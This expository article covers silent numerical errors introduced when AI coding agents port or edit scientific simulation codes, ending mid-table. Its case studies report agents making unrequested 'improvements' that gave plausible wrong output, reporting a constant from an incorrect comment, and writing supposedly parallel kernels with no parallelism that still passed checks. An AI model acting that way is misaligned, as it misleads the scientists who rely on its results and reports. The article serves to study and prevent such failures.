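# Silent numerical errors when AI coding agents modify scientific simulation software

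## Simulation software, coding agents and errors that do not crash

A simulation code is a program that computes how a physical system behaves by solving equations approximately. Scientists rely on such codes to study things they cannot easily experiment on, such as the oceans or the core of a nuclear reactor. Many of these codes are decades old, and researchers have begun using AI coding agents to translate, repair and accelerate them. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs programs and acts on the output over many steps.

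Some of a coding agent's wrong edits stop the program from compiling or make it crash, and somebody then fixes them. Others leave a program that compiles, runs to the end and prints believable but wrong numbers. These edits introduce silent numerical errors, which are faults that change computed results by more than the intended use allows, without a crash or warning.

### A heated rod on a grid

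Take a thin metal rod, hot in the middle, whose two ends stay at 20 degrees. The heat equation describes how the temperature u at each position x changes over time t:

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

In words, a spot hotter than the average of its surroundings cools, a colder spot warms, and the constant α sets how fast. A computer cannot store a temperature for every one of the infinitely many positions on the rod. The programmer therefore picks a row of points a distance Δx apart, moves time forward in steps of length Δt, and replaces the equation with arithmetic:

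new uᵢ = uᵢ + r (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁), where r = α Δt / Δx²

The program applies this line to every point between the ends, then starts again from the new temperatures. With five points and r = 0.25, one step looks like this, next to the output of two faulty versions:

| | Left end | Point 2 | Middle | Point 4 | Right end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct program | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
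| r half as large as it should be | 20 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Minus sign in place of the first plus | 20 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 20 |

Even the correct program departs from the equation, because five points and a finite time step only approximate a continuous rod. This approximation error shrinks as a power of the grid spacing or time step, and that power is the method's order of accuracy. The program also has rounding error, which is usually much smaller, because the computer keeps only about 16 digits in double precision and about 7 in single precision.

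Programming mistakes come on top of both. The wrong sign in the last row makes the hot spot hotter, and after a little more than a thousand steps the numbers are too large for the computer to store, which anyone who plots the result will notice. The halved r is far harder to spot because the rod still cools smoothly, but at half the correct speed. Checking the total heat after this first step would catch neither mistake, because the temperatures in every row add up to 140.

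Testing the program against an oracle, meaning any trusted source of the right answer, does expose the halved r. For the rod, an exact solution can serve as the oracle. If the starting temperature has the shape of half a sine wave above the 20 degrees at the ends, the exact solution keeps that shape and loses 14.3% of its height in the time one step covers. The correct program gives a loss of 14.6%. Halving the grid spacing and quartering the time step brings the loss over the same period to 14.4%, which reduces the error to about a quarter of its previous size. The faulty program gives 7.3%, and 7.4% on the finer grid, because refinement brings it closer to the solution of the wrong equation.

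A comparison like this is called verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. A real rod also loses heat through its sides to the air, which this equation leaves out, so a program that solves it correctly might still predict the wrong temperature.

### What an agent does in a scientific codebase

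Production codes run the same kind of loop with many coupled equations in three dimensions. FESOM2, a model of the global ocean and its sea ice, has about 74,000 lines of core Fortran, the language in which a lot of older scientific software is written. An agent works on such a code inside its repository, which holds the project's source files, tests and build instructions. In *AInsteinBench* (2025), a set of test jobs from six scientific codebases, agents view files, run commands and commit changes. The jobs include fixing numerical instabilities, solvers that fail to settle on an answer, and code that fails to conserve quantities the physics should preserve. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues describe jobs that range from packaging and maintenance to complete rewrites for speed.

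Much of the effort goes into translating code out of Fortran, mainly for hardware reasons. Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026), in *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, note that modern tools support Fortran less and less well, especially on graphics processors (GPUs). They had an agent translate FESOM2 first into C and then into C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets the same source code run on processors from different makers. On its larger grids, the new model ran 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on a GPU node than on a conventional one. *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (2025) splits a smaller translation job among several agents. One translates a routine, another checks that the result is valid C++, and a third repairs it. The pipeline then compiles, runs, tests and speeds up the code.

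In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*, Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to port NICAM, a Japanese climate model, turning about 140,000 lines of Fortran into 35,000 lines of C++ with Kokkos. The agent and a human first agreed on a plan. Then, one module at a time, the agent read the Fortran, wrote the C++, built it and ran tests, returning to editing after any failure. Once the tests passed, a human reviewed the results and the code's structure, and compared a short run of 30 or 60 time steps with the original model.

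The team saved the inputs and outputs of each Fortran routine from a real run, gave the new routine the same inputs and compared the outputs. The Fortran model thus served as a reference implementation, an established program whose output is the oracle for a new or changed one. Two compilers rarely produce identical digits, so such a comparison needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected result that a test accepts. Ren and colleagues normally accepted a relative error of at most 10⁻¹³ or an absolute error of at most 10⁻¹².

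These tests still missed an error. All the atmospheric physics modules had passed, but a run of the combined model showed a systematic discrepancy in the infrared radiation reaching the ground. The full model has to reconstruct the surface temperature at start-up, and the port lacked the code to do this. The tests had a sound reference and a strict tolerance, but they took the surface temperature from saved data, so none of them exercised the reconstruction.

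Other errors come from an agent's efforts to improve the code. Koldunov and colleagues report that an earlier attempt at the FESOM2 port failed because small "improvements" piled up. One replaced a lookup table for ocean mixing with a formula that gave wrong magnitudes. Another divided by a ratio of volumes where the original multiplied by a ratio of areas. Each change produced plausible output, and the cause took a long time to find. On the second attempt, the team required the agent to translate line by line without simplifying anything.

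Better models will not necessarily solve this problem. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) tested language models on writing programs for quantum physics problems. The weaker models mostly failed because their code would not run, while the stronger ones tended to fail through numerical inaccuracy. The result applies only loosely to editing existing solvers, since the models were writing new ones, but it suggests that as models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors will be silent. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) reports that a model may explain the governing physics correctly and still omit required terms from its code.

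### Why legacy codes are exposed

Legacy code is old software still in use whose authors, tests or documentation are partly missing. Nobody knows the right answer for most of what it computes. The rod has an exact solution, but no formula gives the state of the Atlantic after five simulated years, so people wrote an ocean model to compute it. In place of a known answer, the old program's output usually serves as the reference, including any mistakes it contains.

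Tests are often limited as well, and the code's structure makes them hard to add. Many scientific routines read and change data stored elsewhere in the program, so Koldunov and colleagues found it often impractical to test one routine in isolation. Scientific code was already hard to test when Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, ran an automatic fault-finder over 55 Fortran packages in regular use, about 3.3 million lines in all. He found that 28% of the routines exceeded a published guideline's recommended maximum of 200 possible paths from start to finish, and he judged roughly 30% untestable by any standard.

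Agents can also miss conventions that only the maintainers know. A mature simulation model contains many alternative methods, and switches in several places determine which ones a run uses. The agent that ported FESOM2 frequently guessed wrong about which options were active. It also reported the value of a constant from an incorrect comment, and a numerical instability stayed hidden for several working sessions. The team then required the agent to quote the exact line of code for every constant.

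### Two cases from before AI

Human programmers produced silent errors long before agents did. The best measurement of how common these errors are comes from the oil industry, where seismic processing software turns recorded echoes from underground rock into a picture that geologists use to decide where to drill. Rival companies had each written their own software in secret, but from the same or similar published algorithms, so the results could be compared. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) ran nine of these packages, all written in Fortran, on the same data with the same settings. The disagreement between the packages' results grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

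Hatton later wrote that a 46-page document fixed the order of processing and the value of every setting, and that the researchers compared the data after each of 14 standard steps. Once the packages had read the tape, they agreed to within about 0.001%, close to the limit of single precision. By the fourth comparison point they differed by around 8%. The difference grew to between 30 and 100% through the stages with the heaviest computation, and was around 100% at the point where a geologist looks at the picture. Agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one, but some of the geologists' deductions needed two or three. The percentages understate the disagreement, because the researchers had first corrected for shifts of one or two time samples, which are typical of programs that count array positions from the wrong place.

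The spread measures only disagreement between programs, because nobody had the true picture to compare them with. Still, there is strong evidence that programming faults were the cause. One package run on different machines and compilers kept about four figures of agreement, so hardware explains little of the loss. Each of the several times the researchers reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. The companies involved had quality systems and written testing policies.

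Seismic processing analyzes recorded data and is not simulation, but it uses some of the same numerical methods, and Hatton saw no reason to think other fields were free of the problem. He also found that the packages' results clustered instead of scattering at random. Wilson (2021), in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, takes this to mean that different teams make similar mistakes. If so, agreement among several programs is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks.

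The second case involves a single small program. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published structures of two bacterial transporter proteins, MsbA and EmrE. The group used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers work out the arrangement of a crystal's atoms from the pattern of spots it makes when it scatters X-rays. The spots come in pairs of nearly equal brightness, and the small difference within each pair helps distinguish a structure from its mirror image. In the retraction notice for *Structure of MsbA from Vibrio cholera* (2003), the group explained that a data-conversion program had swapped the members of each pair. This reversed the sign of the difference and gave the published structures the wrong handedness.

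Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, deliberately flipped the same sign in two unrelated data sets and processed them with standard software. The statistics that crystallographers watch at this stage were almost indistinguishable from those of the correct data. But he blames the program only in part, because he thinks someone should have caught the error when interpreting the map. Chang's group built a normal protein model into a mirrored map, where it fitted badly, and attributed the bad fit to disorder in the crystal. They then fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which improved the score.

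The error came to light through scientists outside Chang's group. In 2006 Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published the structure of a related protein that contradicted Chang's, and his group retracted five papers. Other scientists had cited those papers 729 times, according to Gawrylewski in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*. Chang traced the error to about ten lines of code. One biologist told Gawrylewski he had known from the start that the structure was wrong "but couldn't prove why". The retraction notice describes the program as in-house, but a 2010 *Nature* article, quoted by Wadler (2011) in *Scientific programming does not compute*, says another laboratory supplied it. The article also gives Chang's explanation that "you just trust the code to do the right job".

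### Four views on what to trust

Coding agents can now rewrite a whole ocean model within weeks, and researchers rely on different safeguards. Some rely on a reference code, as Koldunov and colleagues did when they treated the Fortran original as the specification and counted any departure from it as a bug. Others rely on a scientist's understanding. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) argues that recognising incorrect physics takes expertise that a newcomer to a simulation code lacks. The case for automated mathematical checks is based on the finding in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) that passing an agent's own tests is insufficient evidence of numerical correctness. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) supports accountable human review, arguing that an independent person has to examine the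 work because people can reason beyond the document the agent was given.

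## How an edit changes results without a crash

Few of the edits that cause silent numerical errors look like mistakes. Many are correct in ordinary algebra or would be correct in another programming language. They produce wrong results because computers store each number with a limited number of digits, or because the code follows a convention that isn't visible in the edited line.

### Constants, counters and cancellation

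In Fortran, the way a programmer writes a number decides how many digits the compiler keeps:

```fortran
real(8) :: dt      ! a double-precision variable
dt = 0.1           ! stores 0.10000000149011612
dt = 0.1d0         ! stores 0.1 to about 16 digits
```

A Fortran compiler rounds a plain `0.1` to single precision before storing it in a double-precision variable, which leaves a relative error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. An agent can cause this by shortening `0.1d0` to `0.1`, or by omitting a build option that made double precision the default. Translating the code into C has the opposite effect, because C treats a plain `0.1` as double precision. The translated program uses a more accurate constant but still disagrees with its reference.

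An error in the eighth digit is acceptable in many simulations, but not for every use. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes agents rewriting the core of GAMESS, a quantum chemistry program, in modern Fortran. The team required exact numerical reproduction, reasoning that a wrong answer might pass a test suite but would not match an energy to twelve digits.

Single precision also limits how far a program can count:

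```c
float seconds = 0.0f;
for (long n = 0; n < 20000000; n++)
    seconds += 1.0f;          /* ends at 16777216 */
```

An agent could stop a model's clock by changing `double` to `float` to save memory. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so from 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, the gap between neighbouring numbers is 2, and adding 1 gives a result that rounds back down. A clock that counts seconds by adding 1 therefore stops after 194 days. If the clock also sets the height of the sun, the season stops changing while the simulation keeps running. A test of one simulated month would pass because it ends before the clock stops.

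Subtracting two nearly equal numbers is another way to lose digits:

```python
x = 1e-8
1 - cos(x)            # 0.0
2 * sin(x / 2)**2     # 5e-17
```

The two expressions are algebraically equal. But when x is 10⁻⁸, cos x differs from 1 by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small a difference for double precision to represent. The computer therefore rounds cos x to exactly 1, and the subtraction gives 0. If the next line divides by x², the result is 0 instead of 0.5. An agent that shortens the second form to the first will see no change in any test where x is near 1.

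The textbook formula for quadratic equations has the same weakness. For x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0, it gives −7.45 × 10⁻⁹ for the root nearer zero, whose true value is −1.00 × 10⁻⁸.

### Compiler options that reorder arithmetic

An edit to the build settings can change results while the source code stays the same. Some programs add long lists of numbers with a correction that recovers the digits lost at each addition:

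```c
y = x[i] - c;
t = sum + y;
c = (t - sum) - y;     /* what the last addition lost */
sum = t;
```

In exact algebra the correction `c` is always zero, so a compiler may delete it when options such as `-ffast-math` let it assume exact algebra. An agent trying to speed up the code might well add such an option. *LLM4FP* (2025) used a language model to write programs that expose differences between compilers' numerical results. Differences were most frequent at the most aggressive optimisation level combined with fast-math, and more frequent between a CPU compiler and a GPU compiler than between two CPU compilers.

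Most such differences are tiny. Linck, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX*, compiled one Fortran routine for warm rain in 22 ways and got 15 distinct sets of outputs, but the temperatures never differed by more than about 10⁻¹³ degrees.

A threshold in the code can turn a tiny difference into a visible one. Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, used Claude Code to move 162 kernels (short computational routines, often single loops) of the Japanese weather model CReSS to a GPU. One kernel applies a latent-heat correction if the temperature is at or below 233.16 K. At one grid point the CPU computed 233.16002 K and the GPU 233.16000 K, neighbouring numbers in single precision, so only the GPU applied the correction. Five kernels exceeded the tolerance, each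 at a single array element, and the model's developers judged all five differences acceptable for that simulation. A large local discrepancy is therefore weak evidence of a bug until someone has traced its cause.

### Language models and unstable formulas

A language model that knows numerical analysis could in principle repair formulas like 1 − cos x instead of breaking them. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar, 2026) tested this with four models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS 120B and Phi4 14B. Both of the study's tasks used 256-bit arithmetic as the reference for checking ordinary double-precision results.

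The first task was to find inputs on which a function loses accuracy. The baseline was FPGen, a tool that searches for such inputs by analysing the program's formulas symbolically. On 21 functions from mathematical libraries, the models produced the largest error on nine, FPGen did on another nine, and the results were comparable on three. This count somewhat favours the models because it compares the best result from four models with the result from one tool. The models did well on long statistical formulas and badly on simple sums of products. For the dot product of two vectors, the largest relative error any model triggered was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for FPGen.

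The second task was to rewrite unstable expressions. Nguyen and colleagues built 2,037 of them by inserting known benchmark formulas into one another so that the models could not just recall published answers. The baseline was Herbie, a program that searches for more accurate forms of an expression. Each model got either five independent attempts or up to five rounds with feedback on the measured error.

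| | Herbie | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expressions improved | 93.7% | 67.2% by the four models together, 45.5% by the best one |
| Average gain in accuracy where improved | 11.6% | 10.2% for the best model |
| Improved, among 277 expressions with many-digit constants | 88.1% | 7.9% to 22%, depending on model and prompt |

The models did best where one well-known identity removes the source of the error. In an expression containing 1 − cos u, Claude Opus 4.8 substituted 2 sin²(u/2) and cut the average error from 4.5 to 2.6 bits. Herbie kept the subtraction, approximated the inner terms with polynomials, and raised the error to 15.3 bits. Of the 129 expressions that Herbie failed to improve, 79 were improved by at least one model.

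The failures matter more when an agent is editing simulation code, because many of the rewrites changed the result. With independent attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 removed every condition from about 16% of the expressions. About a third of its rewrites that passed this structural check gave different values from the original. Phi4 changed a threshold from about −1.5 × 10²⁹ to about −1.5 × 10⁸⁰, an edit that compiles but sends the program down the wrong branch. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the errors to the way models split long numbers. GPT-OSS, for example, splits one 21-digit constant into twelve pieces, and one wrong digit changes the value of the whole expression.

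The expressions were artificial and isolated, so these rates do not apply directly to agents working in a repository. An agent can also run programs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models propose rewrites and tools such as Herbie then check or refine them.

### Lowering precision on purpose

Sometimes an edit reduces precision on purpose. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) explains that chip makers now favour the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, which is faster and takes less energy. Scientists who want that speed have to decide which parts of a simulation can use fewer digits. They can also imitate double precision by combining several low-precision numbers, but two single-precision numbers together fall 5 binary digits short of double precision and overflow at the much smaller single-precision limit. An agent that switches a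 program to a library that uses this method changes the program's arithmetic without changing its formulas.

Most of the measured work on lowering precision uses conventional tools, and little so far covers coding agents. *RAPTOR* (2025) lets a scientist lower the precision of chosen regions of a program and observe the effect. It warns that lowering precision indiscriminately can introduce errors that spread and distort the final result. *What Bloats Your Floats?* (2026) lowers the precision of a whole section of a program at once and accepts the change only if the output stays above a set quality despite the added noise. Otherwise, it lists the fields that failed. The tool in *Floating-point autotuning with customized precisions* (2026) works step by step and discards any version that misses the requested number of correct digits. *Precision autotuning for linear solvers via contextual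 bandit-based RL* (2026) uses machine learning to choose number formats, not to edit code.

All of these tools need an accuracy target before they start. An agent told only to make a program faster has no target unless the tests contain one. Koldunov and colleagues avoided the issue by keeping their ocean model in double precision throughout. They expect single precision to make the model faster, but want multi-year climate statistics to justify each change because they think short numerical tests would not be enough.

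### Instability that outlasts the test

Numerical stability is the property that small errors do not grow without bound as a computation proceeds. The heated rod has it only while r = α Δt / Δx² is at most 0.5. To see why, suppose rounding has added a tiny zigzag to the temperatures, +e at one point, −e at the next, and so on. One time step turns the error at a point with +e into

e + r (−e − 2e − e) = (1 − 4r) e

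With r = 0.25 the zigzag vanishes in one step. With r = 0.51 each step multiplies it by −1.04, so it flips sign and grows by 4%. Starting from noise of 10⁻¹⁶ degrees, it reaches only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 100 steps, so a 100-step test passes. It takes about 940 steps to reach 1 degree. A run that ends at step 900 contains errors of about 0.2 degrees and gives no warning, whereas a run of 2,000 steps produces obviously absurd numbers.

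A time step just 2% above the limit can cause this. Refining the grid can too, because r is inversely proportional to the square of the grid spacing. A program that runs safely at r = 0.25 reaches r = 0.51 if someone adds 43% more points without changing the time step. A small test grid can hide the fault. The five-point rod stays stable at r = 0.51 because a zigzag error decays when the row is that short and fixed at both ends. At this value of r, the error grows only on grids with at least 13 points.

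An incorrect comment hid an instability of this type from Koldunov and colleagues. FESOM2 advances in time by extrapolating from its two most recent steps, with an offset of 0.1 in the weights to keep the scheme stable. The agent's port used 10⁻⁹ instead. The effect was negligible at the short time step that the team used for quick checks, but at the production time step the simulation became unstable in the central Arctic after about 110 simulated days. The team now tests the production configuration over one to two simulated years.

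### Factors, array order and signs

Rounding plays no part in a large group of silent errors. A routine expects pressure in pascals and receives hectopascals, or an angle arrives in degrees where the code expects radians. Such faults are often large, yet they survive tests that compare only the shapes of curves:

```python
flux_new = 0.5 * flux_old              # a lost factor of two
np.corrcoef(flux_old, flux_new)[0, 1]  # 1.0
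```

The correlation coefficient subtracts the mean from each curve and divides by its spread. A constant factor multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction equally and cancels:

corr(a, c·a) = c · var(a) / (sd(a) · c · sd(a)) = 1 for any positive c

Correlation also ignores an added constant, so a mix-up of Celsius and kelvin still scores a perfect 1. Scaling both curves to the same peak before plotting hides a constant factor too. Koldunov and colleagues report the average difference next to each correlation, which would reveal either error.

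Even a direct comparison of values can miss a wrong scale factor if the tolerance is absolute and the values are small. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found this flaw in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark of AI-written GPU kernels. In one problem, the correct output has 393,216 entries that sum to 1, so each is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The benchmark accepts differences of up to 10⁻⁴ in single precision, so a kernel passes even if it returns only zeros or values ten times too large.

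Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted nine typical mistakes in GPU kernels, among them a missing factor of 0.5, a forgotten square root and an `=` where the code needs `+=`. All nine passed a check on a single array size. A stricter check, with varied sizes and a double-precision reference, caught all nine and passed the 15 correct kernels. One mistake filled the unused end of a block of memory with the wrong value. It made no difference for rows of 256 numbers, which fill the block exactly, but gave wrong results for rows of 3. Sarkar wrote the faulty versions, so the experiment tests the checks and does not estimate how often models make these mistakes.

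Array order is a particular hazard in translation. Fortran stores a table column by column, and C and Python normally store it row by row:

```python
a = np.fromfile("field.bin").reshape(n, n)             # rows and columns swapped
a = np.fromfile("field.bin").reshape(n, n, order="F")  # as Fortran wrote it
```

The swap doesn't change the sum, mean, maximum or minimum, so a test that checks only these statistics passes. Any test on a symmetric table also passes. Linck and colleagues use an ordinary program, not the language model, to generate this conversion from the Fortran declarations. Their separate test of the conversion uses fields with the same value everywhere, which a swap doesn't change, so the later comparison with Fortran on realistic inputs has to catch any mix-up.

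Signs also depend on conventions. In FESOM2, the corners of every grid triangle must run clockwise, or half the terms in the solver take the wrong sign. The initial ocean data contain the temperature measured at depth, but the model uses potential temperature, the temperature the water would have if brought to the surface without exchanging heat. According to Koldunov and colleagues, skipping the conversion leaves a silent bias in the deep water. The code uses two contradictory conventions for river runoff, depending on which option is active, so a programmer can easily count it twice.

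### Sums across many processors

A parallel reduction combines partial results from many processors into one number, such as a total. The order of the additions matters, because computer addition is not associative:

```python
(1e16 + 1) - 1e16     # 0.0
(1e16 - 1e16) + 1     # 1.0
```

Near 10¹⁶, double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Spreading a sum over more processors also changes the order of addition, and usually the last digits of the result. These differences are normal, but they complicate testing. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tightened the benchmark's tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. On the first level of problems, the share of GPT-5.5's kernels counted as correct fell from 99% to 83%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's share stayed at 83%. The study attributes the drop mainly to legitimate rounding error in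 large sums, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of terms.

Real faults can hide behind this expected variation. OpenMP, a common system for parallel programming, uses annotations to divide a loop among threads that run at the same time:

```c
#pragma omp parallel for       /* missing: reduction(+:total) */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += u[i];
```

With the reduction clause, each thread adds up its own copy of `total`, and OpenMP sums the copies at the end. Without it, all threads update the same variable. Suppose `total` is 10 and two threads each add 1. If both read 10 before either writes, both write 11 and one contribution is lost. This is a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on timing. The program is correct on one thread but may give a slightly different wrong answer each time it runs on many. *A Formal Semantics of C with OpenMP Parallelism (Extended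 Version)* (2026) points out that OpenMP does not check for races, so the programmer must make sure the loop is safe.

Larger machines divide the grid itself. Each process owns a block of cells and keeps copies of its neighbours' edge cells, called a halo, because the update at the edge of a block needs them. Suppose four processes own 100 cells each, every cell holds the value 1, and each process except the last also stores a copy of the first cell of the next block:

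```fortran
local_total = sum(u(1:n))    ! own cells only: 400 in all
local_total = sum(u)         ! own cells and copies: 403 in all
```

The second line overstates the total by 0.75%, though it looks like a harmless shortening of the first. A test with a 1% tolerance still passes. The total is exact on a single process, where there are no copies, but on six processes it is 405 and the same test fails.

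Halo errors were among the most damaging in the FESOM2 port. The original Fortran often computes values for both a process's own points and its halo, but the agent's translation sometimes computed only the process's own points and left old values in the halo. In the worst case, the halo held outdated values of two air-sea exchange coefficients. The sea ice then differed slightly between processes, which made the wind stress differ along shared edges. Terms that should have cancelled did not, and the model stopped conserving water volume at the surface. The resulting instability grew with the square of the time step, so the model kept running with a 500-second step but failed with an 1,800-second one. The team found the cause by copying each suspect field, refreshing the copy's halo and comparing it with the original.

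### How often AI-written parallel code is correct

Models handle simple parallel problems well. In *LLM-HPC++* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude wrote correct parallel programs for the Mandelbrot set, an image whose pixels can be computed independently. LLaMA's multi-process version ran on one process but crashed on more, so the failure was visible.

Accuracy falls when one part of a calculation depends on another. *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (2026) examined 175 kernels written by openly available models working as agents. The three strongest models were correct in all 12 attempts at adding one scaled list of numbers to another, where the elements are independent. Only 4 of 12 kernels were both correct and parallel for Cholesky factorization, which splits a matrix into triangular factors and computes later blocks from earlier ones. One model wrote seven supposedly parallel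 kernels that passed the correctness check but contained no parallelism.

Bantel, Strack and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Performance*, gave ChatGPT-5, Gemini-3 and Qwen-Coder 3 four problems. The hardest was the conjugate gradient method, an iterative equation solver that computes several reductions in every round. Faults such as missing synchronisation and arrays shared incorrectly between threads caused crashes or silent data corruption. Some programs failed only on 24, 48 or 96 cores. The study's 128 tasks do not divide evenly among those core counts, so a test on 2, 4 or 8 cores would have missed the fault.

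*Small Language Models as Compiler Experts* (2025) found that between 82% and 91% of the parallel programs it tested were free of race conditions, depending on the prompt. It reports that automatic detectors rejected every incorrect program, but these detectors only check code as it runs, so they miss races in code that the test never reaches.

High success rates in other evaluations may be weak evidence of numerical accuracy. *More with Less* (2026) reports that CodeRosetta, an earlier translation model, scored 93% for functional correctness on 30 kernels in an evaluation that did not check whether the numbers agreed within rounding.

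The best numerical results come from projects that compared every output with a reference and sent failures back for repair. Linck and colleagues had four models translate the rain routine from Fortran into JAX, a Python library for GPUs. For all six output variables, the accepted translations differed from the original by less than some of the Fortran builds differed from one another. The test covered a single call of a small routine, and the results describe only the versions accepted after any repairs, so they do not show how often a first draft is wrong.

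Hoshino and colleagues checked all 162 kernels against data saved from a real typhoon simulation, but the data came only from each kernel's last run. While copying one kernel into a test program, the agent left out a branch that was inactive during that run. The test program's output still matched the saved data, so the team found the omission only when they ran the whole model.

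## The case for trusting agents where a reference code exists

Some researchers argue that an agent can do most of the work unattended when an established program supplies the right answers. Mishra-Sharma (2026), who works at Anthropic, makes this case most directly in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*. He argues that scientists no longer need to manage every step of a task with a clear scope and a clear measure of success, such as reimplementing a numerical solver or converting an old Fortran program to a modern language. In such work, he writes, "human oversight can be occasional rather than continuous".

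The argument is that a reference code makes up for an agent's poor judgement of its own results. The agent runs both programs, compares their results, edits its code and tries again, as often as needed. *ORB5X* (2026) describes an agent-assisted port of a plasma physics code from Fortran to C++, in which the developers kept a change only if it preserved or improved numerical agreement with the original.

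Language models could not work this way on large codes until recently. *Fortran2CPP* (2024) set up a loop in which two models translated short Fortran programs, compiled them, ran them and repaired the errors. The loop succeeded for 29.6% of programs, but the models also wrote the tests and decided whether the outputs matched. In a separate trial without the loop, GPT-4 Turbo translated 296 parallel programs, of which 70% compiled and 48% passed their tests.

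Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++*, compared each translation's output with that of the original for 344 programs. They rounded every number to four decimal places and scored the outputs' similarity as text. Rounding turns any value smaller than 0.00005 into zero, which hides errors in very small numbers. No language model was free of errors, and they concluded that translation still needed a human, but a year later agents were porting whole ocean and atmosphere models.

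### How an agent works against a reference

The team first freezes the reference code at one version, one build and one set of settings. If the reference keeps changing, nobody can tell which program caused a new discrepancy. The team then chooses inputs, which should switch on every option the new code has to support.

Next, the team saves intermediate quantities as well as final results. Ren and colleagues tested each NICAM routine on saved Fortran inputs, so an error in one routine could not affect the test of the next. Some intermediate values change a lot when the input changes slightly. For these, Ren and colleagues documented an exception to the usual tolerance and applied strict tolerances to the quantities the model computed from them.

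Intermediate values also let an agent find a fault by bisection, which means halving the suspect part of the program again and again. Suppose a calculation has 16 stages and its final result is 3% off:

| Compare after stage | Relative difference | The fault is in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻² | stages 1 to 16 |
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | stages 9 to 16 |
| 12 | 3 × 10⁻² | stages 9 to 12 |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | stage 11 or 12 |
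| 11 | 3 × 10⁻² | stage 11 |

Once the final result has been compared, four more comparisons are enough to locate the fault, and a calculation with 1,000 stages would need about ten. The method assumes that there is only one fault and that its effect stays visible in every later stage.

After each change, the agent reruns all the earlier tests, because a fix in one place can break something elsewhere. Mishra-Sharma suggests instructing the agent never to save a version that makes a passing test fail.

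That rule can also keep an agent from making progress. Li and colleagues describe one project, rustar-aligner, a rewrite of STAR, which is a program that finds where fragments of RNA belong in a genome. The agents got stuck at about 90% agreement with STAR. Several faults overlapped, so repairing any one lowered the score, and the agents then undid the repair. The team got past this by allowing temporary drops in the score. They also let the agent add diagnostic output to STAR, so that it could follow single fragments through both programs and see where they diverged. Some faults were as small as a `>=` where STAR has `>`.

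### A cosmology solver in a few days

Mishra-Sharma tried the approach on a Boltzmann solver, a program that calculates how light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter evolved in the early universe. It uses the results to predict the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Cosmologists already have trusted solvers, such as CLASS and CAMB. He wanted a version in JAX that could also calculate how its predictions change with each input parameter, which speeds up fitting a model to data. He had only a general knowledge of the field and could not have written the program himself in a reasonable time.

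The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and CLASS was the reference code. The target was agreement with CLASS to within 0.1%, because CLASS and CAMB typically agree that closely. The agent kept a log of its progress, including failed approaches, so that later sessions would not repeat them. It also wrote tests against CLASS and ran them as it worked. Mishra-Sharma sometimes checked its progress on his phone.

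Within a few days, the solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its outputs. That is remarkable for so little supervision, but it doesn't show that the solver met the 0.1% target. Mishra-Sharma says the solver is not production-grade because it doesn't match CLASS accurately enough in some regimes.

The agent could have checked its results against the reference code for any set of cosmological parameters, but for a while it tested only one set. It also spent hours on bugs that, according to Mishra-Sharma, a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. Even with a reference code, an agent has to decide which numbers to compare and work out why they differ.

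### OpenAI's eight projects

The broadest collection of cases is Li and colleagues' field report, which OpenAI published in July 2026. It covers eight projects, and the people who ran them wrote the accounts.

| Project | The agents' task | How the result compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HI.SIM | Speed up a program that simulates DNA sequencing | Byte-identical output, 31% less running time |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrite STAR in the language Rust | 99.8% agreement with STAR on single-end data, 99.9% on paired-end data |
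| MHCflurry | Move an immunology model to a new machine-learning library | All predictions within small tolerances on 315 test cases |
| RustQC | Combine 15 quality-control tools into one | Numerically equivalent output, 60 times faster |
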